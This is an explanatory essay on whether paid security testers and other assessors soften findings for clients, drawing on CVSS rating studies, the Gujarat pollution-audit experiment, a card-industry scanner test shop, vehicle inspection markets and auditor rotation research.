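| Attack complexity | Low | High |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | Low |
| Loss of integrity | None | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| **Base score** | **5.3 (medium)** | **3.7 (low)** |

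Each choice has a fixed number. The formula multiplies the four numbers for the attack by a constant. For the draft report, this gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The limited loss of confidentiality adds 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. The total, rounded up to one decimal place, is 5.3. Rating the attack complexity as high replaces 0.77 with 0.44, which lowers the result for the attack to 2.22 and the total to 3.7.

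A merchant passes a card-industry scan only if every score is below 4.0. If this were the only weakness on its site scoring 4.0 or more, the change to attack complexity would turn a fail into a pass.

The engineers may be right, because CVSS bases attack complexity on whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and a restart looks like such a condition. But if the attacker can run a program that sends the request every second for a month, waiting for a restart takes no effort, and the testers may reasonably keep their first answer. A reader of the final report sees only the score of 3.7 and perhaps the eight choices behind it, and can't tell from these whether the engineers persuaded the testers with evidence or the testers gave way to keep the client.

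The reader could use the US National Vulnerability Database to look up the score of a known flaw in a widely used product, but it will not usually list a flaw in the payroll company's own software.

### How often honest raters disagree

FIRST intends CVSS scores to be the same whoever does the scoring. To see whether they are, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of six and a half years' experience. Each scored four of eight weaknesses from short written descriptions. The researchers chose common types of weakness and concentrated on three judgements that experts had called troublesome.

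The raters disagreed widely about the same weaknesses. In one case, an attacker could plant code on a web page that would run in every visitor's browser. When asked whether the attack needs another person to do something, 42% of raters said no and 58% said yes, which is correct according to the CVSS documents because someone has to visit the page. One participant said that asking ten people whether damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component was like tossing ten coins. Raters split roughly 60 to 40 on that question for every weakness where the researchers examined it.

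People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, though those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read the documents, and the median assessment took five minutes.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell into a different severity band, although the descriptions were the same and no contract depended on the scores.

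The study did not cover attack complexity, the judgement in the payroll example, because it depends too much on a system's setup to fit into a short description. That dependence probably makes it even more open to dispute in a real test, where the client's engineers know the setup and the testers have seen it for a week. Earlier research suggests that the problem extends beyond a few judgements. Wunder and colleagues cite a survey by Holm and Afridi of an older version of CVSS, in which 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the national database.

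Honest disagreement about severity is so common that a single low rating can't prove a tester softened it. The direction of changes across many ratings is better evidence. When Wunder's participants changed their minds, 27 of the new severities were higher and 24 were lower, about what chance would produce, whereas pressure from clients would mostly lower ratings.

Raters can also choose a CVSS score first and then pick the judgements that produce it. One participant thought the calculated score for a minor issue was too high, so they forced it down by setting the attack vector to "physical", which means an attacker has to touch the machine. No client was involved, and the low score may have been fair. But a tester under pressure could do the same, and the report would look just as precise. Another participant called CVSS a "veneer of objectivity" for whatever opinion the scorer already held.

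### Inconsistent reports

Many testing firms don't rely on CVSS alone. Knowles and colleagues found that some rated findings as high, medium or low, some used their own variants of CVSS, and others combined several measures in a grid. Clients struggled to compare results from different firms or track their own progress from year to year. A company that changes testers may therefore appear to improve only because the new firm gives similar flaws lower ratings.

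Testers strongly opposed a compulsory scoring system because they saw their own judgement as a large part of what they were selling. As a compromise, some suggested that clients ask for the unmodified CVSS score alongside the firm's preferred rating. This would also let outside readers see where a firm had departed from the standard score and ask why.

The reports also varied greatly in quality. Of eight clients from eight organisations, one was "very impressed", while another said that reports were often just the output of Nessus, an automated scanner, saved as a PDF. Larger clients, which tended to have more technical staff, noticed more variation than smaller ones. The likelier explanation seems to be that smaller clients found it harder to recognise a poor report, though they may have bought from better firms. Testers were content with their own reports but scathing about their competitors',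 and one said, "I've never seen any 'wow' reports, but a lot of bad ones."

Only nine of the people from testing firms said their reports included a command or script demonstrating each weakness. Another tester called leaving it out a business decision, because a client that can't repeat the attack has to pay for a retest. An independent reviewer would also need the command or script to check whether a rating was too low.

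Testers have even less to guide them when they rate flaws in systems built on AI models. According to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), testers may call a single harmful output a critical vulnerability in one report and dismiss repeated manipulation of a model as a quality problem in another. The paper proposes that ratings account for how reliably an attacker can produce the behaviour, what the AI system has the authority to do, and whether a person checks its actions. Until testers agree on such rules, they will find it hard to prove a client wrong when it disputes a rating.

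### When the client is right

Clients often have good grounds to object. Include Security points out that testers do not know a client's budget, plans, risk tolerance or the business value of each part of a system. A weakness in an application that the company will switch off next month deserves less attention than the same weakness in its main product. *Decoding Pentest Findings*, a webinar summary by the testing firm SecureLayer7, gives the example of an education app where requiring complex passwords might annoy pupils without making anyone safer.

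Testers also rate some weaknesses too severely. Wunder and colleagues asked their participants to rate a web server that showed visitors its software version. This helps an attacker look up known flaws but does no damage by itself, so under the CVSS rules it should score zero. Only about 9% of the raters gave it zero, and the most common severity was medium. A merchant that failed a scan because of such a rating would be right to complain.

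In *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?*, another TrustedSec article, Sullivan (2025) describes clients who ask why a minor issue is in the report at all. Sullivan says that testers who find nothing serious may still report low-severity issues and departures from best practice, and denies that this is filler. The advice may well be useful, but it also suits testers who don't want to hand over a thin report.

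A lower rating in the final report could be a correction or a softening. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) offers a workable way to tell them apart. Its rules are for autonomous AI testing tools, but they suit human testers just as well. The tester separates what the evidence proves from what the report claims could follow. If the proven part matters for security, the tester keeps it in the report, removes the unsupported claim and lowers the severity to match. If the proven part is harmless, the tester records it as an observation. The tester drops the finding only if the evidence supports neither part.

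Suppose the testers show that the payroll website allows unlimited password guesses, and they claim that an attacker could take over any account. The client replies that every user also needs a code from a phone. If that is true, the testers must withdraw the claim about taking over accounts and should lower the severity rating. The website still lacks a limit on guesses, so that finding should stay in the report. Deleting it would soften the report even though the client's objection was correct. The paper also recommends that testers record possible damage separately from the damage they demonstrated. Otherwise, a tester who stops early to avoid breaking a live system would understate the danger.

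The phone code is a compensating control, another defence that makes up for a weakness. Mogull told Vaas that everyone in the card industry relied on such controls and that they were a "real gray area". In CVSS, the base score describes the weakness wherever it occurs, and an optional environmental score adjusts it for one company's circumstances, including compensating controls. A tester who accepts the client's argument can leave the base score at 5.3 and print a lower environmental score beside it, so a reader can see both the weakness and the reason for discounting it. Only 55% of the participants in Wunder's survey used the environmental score or CVSS's other optional score at work.

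A client may also accept a weakness because repairing it would cost too much. Include Security then keeps the finding and prints the client's explanation in the follow-up report.

Even honest corrections can make a report too favourable to the client, because clients seldom ask for a higher rating. Suppose the testers rate ten of a report's 100 findings too high and ten too low, and the client successfully disputes eight of the high ratings. The final report is more accurate than the draft, with 12 errors instead of 20, but ten of those errors favour the client and only two go against it. To restore the balance, a second reviewer would need to look for ratings that were too low.

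### How common softening is

None of this testimony shows how often softening happens. Testers have a business reason to talk about refusing a client's demands and to keep quiet about giving in. Clients in the BSI and Lancaster interviews talked about what other clients did. If testers soften reports without realising it, as psychologists suspect, even a candid tester could not say how often it happens.

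Published statistics do not show how often severity ratings are lowered. AppSec Labs' *What 890 security engagements actually find* covers 6,643 findings, mostly from penetration tests for 167 clients. The firm rated about half of the findings low and 15.7% high or critical, and 234 of the engagements produced no findings at all. Because the figures include only the firm's own ratings, they cannot show whether these results reflect secure systems, narrow scopes or lenient ratings.

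More recent academic work has studied other questions, such as how well customers understand the findings in a report, set priorities and act on them (Galanska, Kruzikova et al., *From Reports to Actions*, 2025).

A proper estimate would need a random sample of draft reports from many firms, together with the final versions and the testers' notes. Independent raters would then have to judge whether the evidence supported each change, without knowing which version came first. Counting the ratings that fell would not be enough, since honest corrections also tend to lower them. If the raters disagreed as much as Wunder's did, several would have to assess each finding.

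Other fields routinely check work in this way. Michel, a US Air Force veteran, describes how the Air Force independently verifies 5% of the work of the staff who calibrate its instruments. In 2017, Michel knew of no security compliance scheme with equivalent standards. A researcher who wanted to do the same for penetration tests would first need the drafts. Getting them would usually require the clients' approval, and the clients who had pressed hardest for changes could refuse.

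## Controlled experiments on assessors paid by those they assess

Researchers can find out how often assessors give false reports if they can establish the facts themselves. In Gujarat, India, economists had independent engineers repeat auditors' pollution readings. In the United States, computer scientists built an online shop full of known flaws and ordered security scans of it. Neither experiment involved penetration testers, but in both, assessors passed clients that should have failed.

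### Gujarat's old audit system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the later experiment had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

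Duflo and colleagues describe several safeguards in the scheme. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and they could lose the certificate for an inaccurate report. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, so rotation was already compulsory in Gujarat, at least on paper.

The scheme still worked badly. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported some readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them, so auditors ran little risk in making up numbers.

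### What the economists changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of being checked but not which visits the colleges would pick. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter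 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system. The researchers did not warn those plants' auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so these backchecks showed how auditors behaved when they had little reason to expect a check.

### False readings under each system

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but the colleges' backchecks found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the backchecks.

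The auditors had apparently invented many of their readings, choosing figures that passed without looking too good. Honest readings could also bunch if plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. But in either case the backchecks would have bunched in the same place, and they did not.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. The economists used the difference, 29 percentage points, to measure false compliance, meaning readings reported as within the limit that should have failed.

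The new system cut false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly five points. Some auditors were still misreporting their figures. Under the new system, 39% of particulate readings fell in the narrow range just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the most polluting plants skipped audits more often under one system than the other. The share of plants that filed was similar in both groups. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble all the plants, the result for false compliance hardly changed.

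### The same auditors in both groups

Choosing the plants at random made the two groups of plants alike, but not their auditors, because audit firms volunteered for the new system and honest firms may have been keener to join. The economists could check this because nine of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at once.

These firms reported differently depending on which plant they were visiting. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found that the new system made auditors 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The difference was 15 points when they compared all the auditors. So the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system, or from higher earnings making auditors more willing to report honestly. A firm that earned more under the new system also had that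 extra money when it audited its other plants.

One within-firm result is less certain. The economists measured how far the auditors' readings fell below the backchecks. The improvement was smaller when they compared each firm with itself than when they compared all auditors, and the within-firm improvement could be due to chance.

Still, this is the most useful finding for anyone who buys or reads penetration tests, because it suggests that leniency depends heavily on the terms of the job. A scheme that only screens firms before approving them would have struggled to separate honest from dishonest auditors in Gujarat, because they were sometimes the same firms.

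### Why the four changes cannot be separated

The economists introduced random assignment, central payment, backchecks and pay for accuracy together because they had too few plants to test each change separately. The flat fee was also nearly twice the usual price. The 80% fall in false compliance therefore reflects all these changes combined, and nobody can tell from the experiment how much random assignment alone would have reduced it.

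Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, and backchecks would give auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements might still skip them. Without checks, auditors would probably keep any extra pay rather than spend it on measurements. These arguments are persuasive, but the experiment did not test them.

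The accuracy pay probably helped, though something else could have changed when it began. At that point, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings vary, while reports from the old system did not jump. The accuracy pay cannot explain the whole difference, because auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

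Tentative evidence also suggests that backchecks improved accuracy. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, probably because they had realised that the colleges might backcheck those plants too.

False reporting was widespread despite the three-year rotation limit. The experiment did not vary the limit, so it cannot show whether reports would have been even worse without it. A company that changes penetration testers every three years but picks each new firm itself has much the same arrangement as the plants in Gujarat had.

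### Whether the plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its responses. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at high risk of these penalties and other plants at little risk.

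A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also made the average reduction in pollution look larger. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They preferred the larger figure because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very high.

The researchers ran a second trial alongside the first, in which extra inspection teams raised the number of government inspections at some plants from about two to four a year. A report to the trial's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results. The regulator cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. Similarly,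 more frequent penetration tests may achieve little if nobody makes the company act on the findings.

### What Gujarat did next

The regulator adopted much of the new system. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funded the trial, reports that a revised scheme of January 2015 combined random allocation of auditors with a preset fee and rechecks by academic experts. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, adds that software makes the random choice, so neither auditors nor officials can influence it. Plants still pay the fee, and neither account mentions a bonus for accuracy. The regulator was still assigning auditors at random in April 2020, according to *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from Simpliance, a company that tracks regulations.

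Both 3ie and J-PAL have an interest in presenting the reform as a success. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is much less favourable. It examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. The readings in these reports did not match those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated the total pollution a plant emitted, and five of those calculations were wrong. The public could not see any of the reports. The chapter concludes that the scheme's purpose "is defeated".

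The complaints show that an independent auditor can still produce an incomplete report, and that a regulator can fail to notice or object. They do not show that assigned auditors returned to false reporting. The chapter does not state whether their readings were too low, and readings from different days can differ without any false reporting. It also does not compare these auditors with ones the plants had chosen.

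Random assignment of auditors has also spread beyond Gujarat. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the regulator in another Indian state, exempts a class of moderately polluting industries from routine inspection if they submit a yearly audit. The board picks the auditor at random, sets the auditor's rate and pays it, while the industries pay a fee to the board.

National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment of auditors. However, they also permit audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself, and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules ban financial ties between auditors and the industries they audit but do not address conflicts arising from how auditors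 are paid. A company that can still hire its own auditor for some purposes may be able to reward a helpful one.

### An online shop with 35 flaws

The second experiment is closer to penetration testing because it concerned computer security. Rahaman and colleagues tested how strictly approved scanning vendors in the card industry certify online shops. They used software that real shops use to build a working site with accounts, a shopping cart and a dummy payment system, and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and card-industry rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 before passing.

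The researchers ordered scans from six services under the shop's name, as an ordinary customer would. They paid for four and used free trials of the other two, which had the same features as the paid versions. After each scan they fixed only what the service told them to fix, then scanned again until the shop passed. The service had either missed or chosen to tolerate the flaws that remained.

All six scanning services certified the shop even though it still had major flaws. The researchers numbered the services to hide their names, and the table uses those numbers. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's system and produced the same results, although it charged $495 a year and Scanner 1 charged $2,995.

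| Service | Approved by the card industry's council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Found but tolerated |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Five of the six services broke the council's scanning guidelines by passing a shop despite finding flaws that should have failed it. The paper's abstract gives the number as six, but its results section supports five. The exception was Scanner 2, which required a repair for every flaw it reported, including one that did not exist. It still missed eight real flaws, although repairing another flaw incidentally removed one of them.

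The sample is very small, and two services shared a system, so there are effectively five sets of results. The researchers chose vendors that looked reputable and that they could afford, so the results cannot show how common such failures are among all vendors. Even so, the study found that a shop could pay an approved vendor and pass while its site was easy to attack.

### Weak tools or weak incentives

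The failures may have occurred because merchants choose and pay their scanning vendors. Grossman, the scanning executive, had described customers who only needed to pass. Rahaman and colleagues likewise suggest that a strict vendor may lose frustrated customers to a lenient one.

Yet many of the missed flaws were just hard for software to find. Eight of the 29 were in the shop's own application, including one that let an attacker enter database commands through a login form. Scanner 2 found two of these, and the other services found none. The shop logged between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanning system, many of them probing for such flaws.

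The researchers then took seven flaws that every card-industry service had either missed or left in place and ran four general website scanners on them, two commercial and two free and open-source. The commercial scanners found none of the seven, and each free one found one. Merchants don't pay the developers of open-source tools for certification, so a wish to please merchants cannot explain the flaws those tools missed. But vendors might have built better tools if merchants had rewarded them for finding more flaws, so the experiment cannot separate technical limits from the effect of incentives.

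Softening looks more likely where services found a flaw but did not fail the shop for it. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only Scanners 2 and 5 failed it for this. The other four rated the problem low severity or informational, although the guidelines called for an automatic failure. Weak tools cannot explain those four ratings, because the tools had detected the problem.

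No client had pressed for those low ratings, since the scans ran automatically and the researchers never disputed a result. The vendors may have set lenient defaults to attract customers, or they may have misread the rules. Finding out would require having the same vendors scan the same shop for a bank that wanted strict results. Rahaman and colleagues made no such comparison, so they tested only the quality of scans that the client paid for. Only the Gujarat experiment tested the effect of changing how assessors are chosen and paid.

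The experiment also casts doubt on approval tests. Before approving vendors, the council makes them scan its own deliberately flawed systems, so the approved services had already passed a similar test, but they knew then that the council was watching. A council member told the researchers that stopping vendors from gaming this test was a priority. The member also said that the council warns or removes vendors after feedback from their customers, but a merchant given an easy pass has little reason to send any.

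### Flaws in real shops

Rahaman and colleagues next tested 1,203 real websites that took card payments. To avoid disrupting the sites, they checked for only 17 of the flaws, using a tool that sent very few requests. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them, and 43% had two or more.

Much of the 86% comes from one rule. Of the 1,031 shops with a disqualifying flaw, 760 loaded outside code without checking whether it had been tampered with, a flaw that only Scanner 2 had flagged on the test site. Other, more alarming problems were rarer, with 169 shops that could send sensitive information without encryption and 59 that exposed their database to the internet.

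These figures are weaker evidence about the vendors than the planted flaws are. The researchers did not see the shops' certificates, but assumed that most shops had passed a scan because banks require one. Some shops may have changed their sites after passing, and some banks may never have checked. The survey still suggests that the test shop was not a rare exception.

### What carries over to penetration tests

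The Gujarat result probably applies to penetration testing in direction, but the size of the effect may differ. Auditors in Gujarat were selling audits for less than the cost of the measurements, and many made up their figures. A penetration tester who spends a week attacking a system normally does real work, so there may be fewer false reports to prevent. The regulator in Gujarat could also shut a plant down, whereas a customer who reads a penetration test report can usually only take its business elsewhere.

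Replacing the tester every year would also lose more knowledge of the client than replacing a pollution auditor every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an assessor needs a lot of time to learn about each client. A regulator could, for example, assign a testing firm for two or three years and then replace it.

The largest difference is that the colleges in Gujarat could backcheck an audit by measuring the same chimney again, whereas a penetration test is an open-ended search. Repeating the reported attacks does not reveal the flaws that the report left out.

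A second team can help estimate roughly how many flaws the first team left out of its report. Suppose the first team reports 12 flaws, the second reports 15, and nine appear in both reports. The second team found nine of the first team's 12, or three-quarters. If it also found three-quarters of all the flaws, there are about 20, and the first team left out eight. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The method wrongly assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also cannot show whether the first team missed the eight flaws or found them and chose not to report them.

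The bunching in Gujarat suggests a cheaper check. A merchant fails a card-industry scan at a CVSS score of 4.0, so pressure to pass should push scores just below 4.0. An analyst could compare scores from client-selected testers with those from assigned testers on similar systems, and look for an excess just under the limit. The comparison is necessary because CVSS produces some scores more often than others, so a cluster at 3.7 would prove little by itself. This check would detect biased ratings but not omitted findings.

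### An experiment on penetration testers

Planting flaws would give a clearer answer because the researchers would know which flaws the systems contained. They could build a realistic copy of a payroll company's systems with 20 flaws in it. Before testing, a panel of experts would independently rate the severity of each flaw, and the researchers would use only those on which the panel broadly agreed. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement over severity could hide any softening of the testers' ratings.

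The researchers would then hire testing firms on one of two sets of terms, chosen at random. They would tell half the firms that the payroll company had picked them, needed the report to reassure a customer, and would choose next year's tester after reading it. They would tell the other half that an independent body had assigned them and that the company had no say in their future work. The fee, scope and number of days would be the same for both groups, so higher pay could not explain the results, as it partly might in Gujarat. With enough money, the researchers could also promise a backcheck to half of each group, which would let them measure the effects of assignment and backchecks separately.

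Every firm would send a draft, and the supposed client would reply with the same scripted objections. Some would be correct, such as pointing out a second defence that blocks an attack, while others would be plausible but false. A good tester would accept only the correct ones. If client-selected testers accepted more of the false objections than assigned testers did, that would be direct evidence that testers downgrade severity to please a client.

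The copied systems would also record everything the testers did. If the records showed that a team had used a flaw to read payslips but left the flaw out of its final report, the team had withheld something it knew, whereas a team that never went near the flaw had missed it. The experiment could therefore distinguish poor searching from softened reporting, which neither the Gujarat trial nor the scanner test could fully do.

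An experiment comparing client-selected testers with assigned ones would need many tests. Suppose client-selected testers reported 60% of the planted flaws with a fair rating, and assigned testers reported 75%. If the result for each flaw were independent, the researchers would need about 149 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But results within a test are correlated, because a weak team will miss many flaws. With 20 flaws per test and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, to about 715 flaws, or 36 tests, in each group. At £20,000 a test, all 72 would cost about £1.4 million. If each testing firm did one test as the client's choice and one by assignment, with different flaws, the experiment could need fewer tests and would repeat the most convincing comparison from Gujarat.

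The researchers would need to hide the experiment, because testers who suspected one would be on their best behaviour, as scanning vendors presumably are during the council's exam. But deceiving firms into weeks of work for a fictitious client would be hard to justify, even at full pay. The researchers could follow the Gujarat approach by telling firms in advance that some of their jobs over the next two years would be experimental, without saying which. They might also have to keep the firms anonymous, as Rahaman and colleagues did because some vendors' terms forbid publishing test results.

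A fictitious client could not fully reproduce a valuable relationship built over several years, so the experiment would probably understate the pressure on testers who depend on a large client. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment on human penetration testers. An approval scheme such as CHECK would be well placed to run one, because it could make taking part a condition of approval.

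## Observational studies of client choice, long relationships and rotation

Until someone runs such an experiment, the next best evidence comes from markets with records of thousands of assessments, such as garages' tests of car exhausts, private auditors' inspections of factories and accountants' checks of company accounts. Researchers have used these records to compare what assessors report under different arrangements. Nobody assigned the arrangements at random, so the researchers had to rule out other reasons for any differences they found.

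### Garages that compete for drivers

Most US states with emissions tests license private garages to carry them out. The driver picks the garage and wants to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a station that lost a driver could also lose years of repair work.

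The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and allowed for the make, model, age and mileage of every car. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93%. Since 7% of cars failed, the rise is equivalent to slightly more than 1% of failures becoming passes.

Nearby rivals did not make stations more lenient if they tested only their owner's fleet, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Rivals also made no clear difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch. This suggests that stations in crowded areas were lenient because they competed for customers, and not for some other reason, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours. The effect came from cars of model year 2000 or older, which were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase the fault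 codes in a car's computer just before a test. This leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete, and the rules allowed more incomplete checks for older cars.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, give a reason to doubt that an effect this small means client choice does little harm. In Chile the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas had only one. The economists used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to see what happened at existing stations when a new competitor arrived.

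Pass rates rose by nearly ten percentage points for the whole inspection, which covers safety as well as exhaust. For exhaust alone they rose from 90% to about 95%, which halved the failure rate. The rise was largest where a station lost a monopoly, and further competitors raised pass rates little more. It began at least six months before the new station opened, apparently because existing stations wanted to be known for easy passes by the time it did.

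Air pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a competitor arrived. This suggests that many of the extra passes were wrong, although some may have gone to sound cars that a monopoly station would have failed. The rise is surprisingly large given that about one more old car in 20 passed, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The economists found no effect on road accidents.

Barahona and colleagues think the New York effect is tiny because drivers already had many stations to choose from, and many of those stations were lenient before the next rival arrived. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect. If they are right, the New York figure measures the effect of adding one more rival and is weak evidence about the effect of letting drivers choose at all. Clients of penetration testers can already choose among many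 firms, so approving a few more or fewer would probably change little. For car inspections, they propose giving each area to a single firm, or assigning drivers to stations and taxing those who switch.

Rating agencies seem to respond to competition in a similar way. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that bond ratings rose and became less informative to investors after a third agency entered the market.

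### Factory auditors who come back

Many clothing and toy brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. They counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, safety and minimum pay, and compared each factory with itself over time.

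The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2, when someone on the team had audited the factory before, after adjusting for the number of earlier audits. The adjustment was needed because returning auditors only appear at later audits, when a factory has had time to fix things. Auditors found nearly three fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, and without the adjustment these repairs would have been attributed to familiarity. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so the factories were probably not asking for lenient auditors to return.

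Nobody repeated these audits, so the study can't show which count was right. A returning auditor may go easier on managers they know, or may keep looking in the same places. A newcomer may also misunderstand something and report a violation that an auditor who knew the factory would not.

Skill mattered about as much as familiarity. Each extra in-house training course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. A client that switches to a less skilled team of penetration testers could easily lose more than it gains.

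Payment had a larger effect. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. The brand nearly always decided who would pay and which factories to audit, so payment may influence auditors even when the factory has little choice. However, brands that make factories pay may care less about the results, and auditors may report fewer violations because they notice this.

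Bond ratings offer a cleaner comparison, because two agencies often rate the same bond. Short and colleagues cite Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), who studied Standard & Poor's before and after it switched from charging investors for ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's already charged the issuers. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, but not afterwards.

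### Why voluntary changes mislead

To study rotation, a researcher could compare clients that changed their assessor with clients that stayed. But companies usually change for a reason, and that reason may affect the result. The payroll company might replace its penetration testers because it has suffered a breach and wants a more thorough firm, or because the old firm was too strict. If ten companies switch for the first reason and ten for the second, the average number of findings may not change, even though each switch changed the number at that company.

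Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied financial audits of listed companies in 29 European countries. In years with a new audit firm, 7% of audit reports included a warning that the company might not survive, compared with 4% in years without any change. New auditors may be stricter, or companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, and it is hard to separate the two explanations.

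A law that forces every company to change auditors after a set number of years removes much of this problem, because the company no longer picks the moment. The sudden loss of an auditor has the same effect, as when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to find new auditors. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, describe the research on those clients as conflicting, with some studies finding better audits afterwards and others worse. Andersen's clients are also unusual, because their new auditors had special reason to distrust Andersen's work.

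### Countries that forced auditors to rotate

Italy has the longest experience with mandatory audit firm rotation, which it adopted in 1975. In the period researchers have studied, a listed company appointed an audit firm for three years, could renew the appointment twice, and had to change firms after nine years.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta examined 171 companies from 1985 to 2004. They measured how far each company's stock, unpaid customer bills and similar items exceeded the level its sales would normally require, since an excess can be a sign of overstated profits. The measure was lower by 1.2% of sales in an auditor's last three-year term than in its first. The researchers think auditors become stricter once the client can no longer rehire them. Theorists disagree about whether to expect this. Of two models the paper cites, Lu and Sivaramakrishnan's predicts that auditors grow more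 conservative over their permitted time with a client, while Elitzur and Falk's predicts that planned audit quality falls to its lowest in the last period.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, also studied Italy but reached the opposite conclusion about the rule. They found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than in later years. New audit firms spent 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees. Outgoing firms did not cut their effort, but charged 7% more than normal in their final year.

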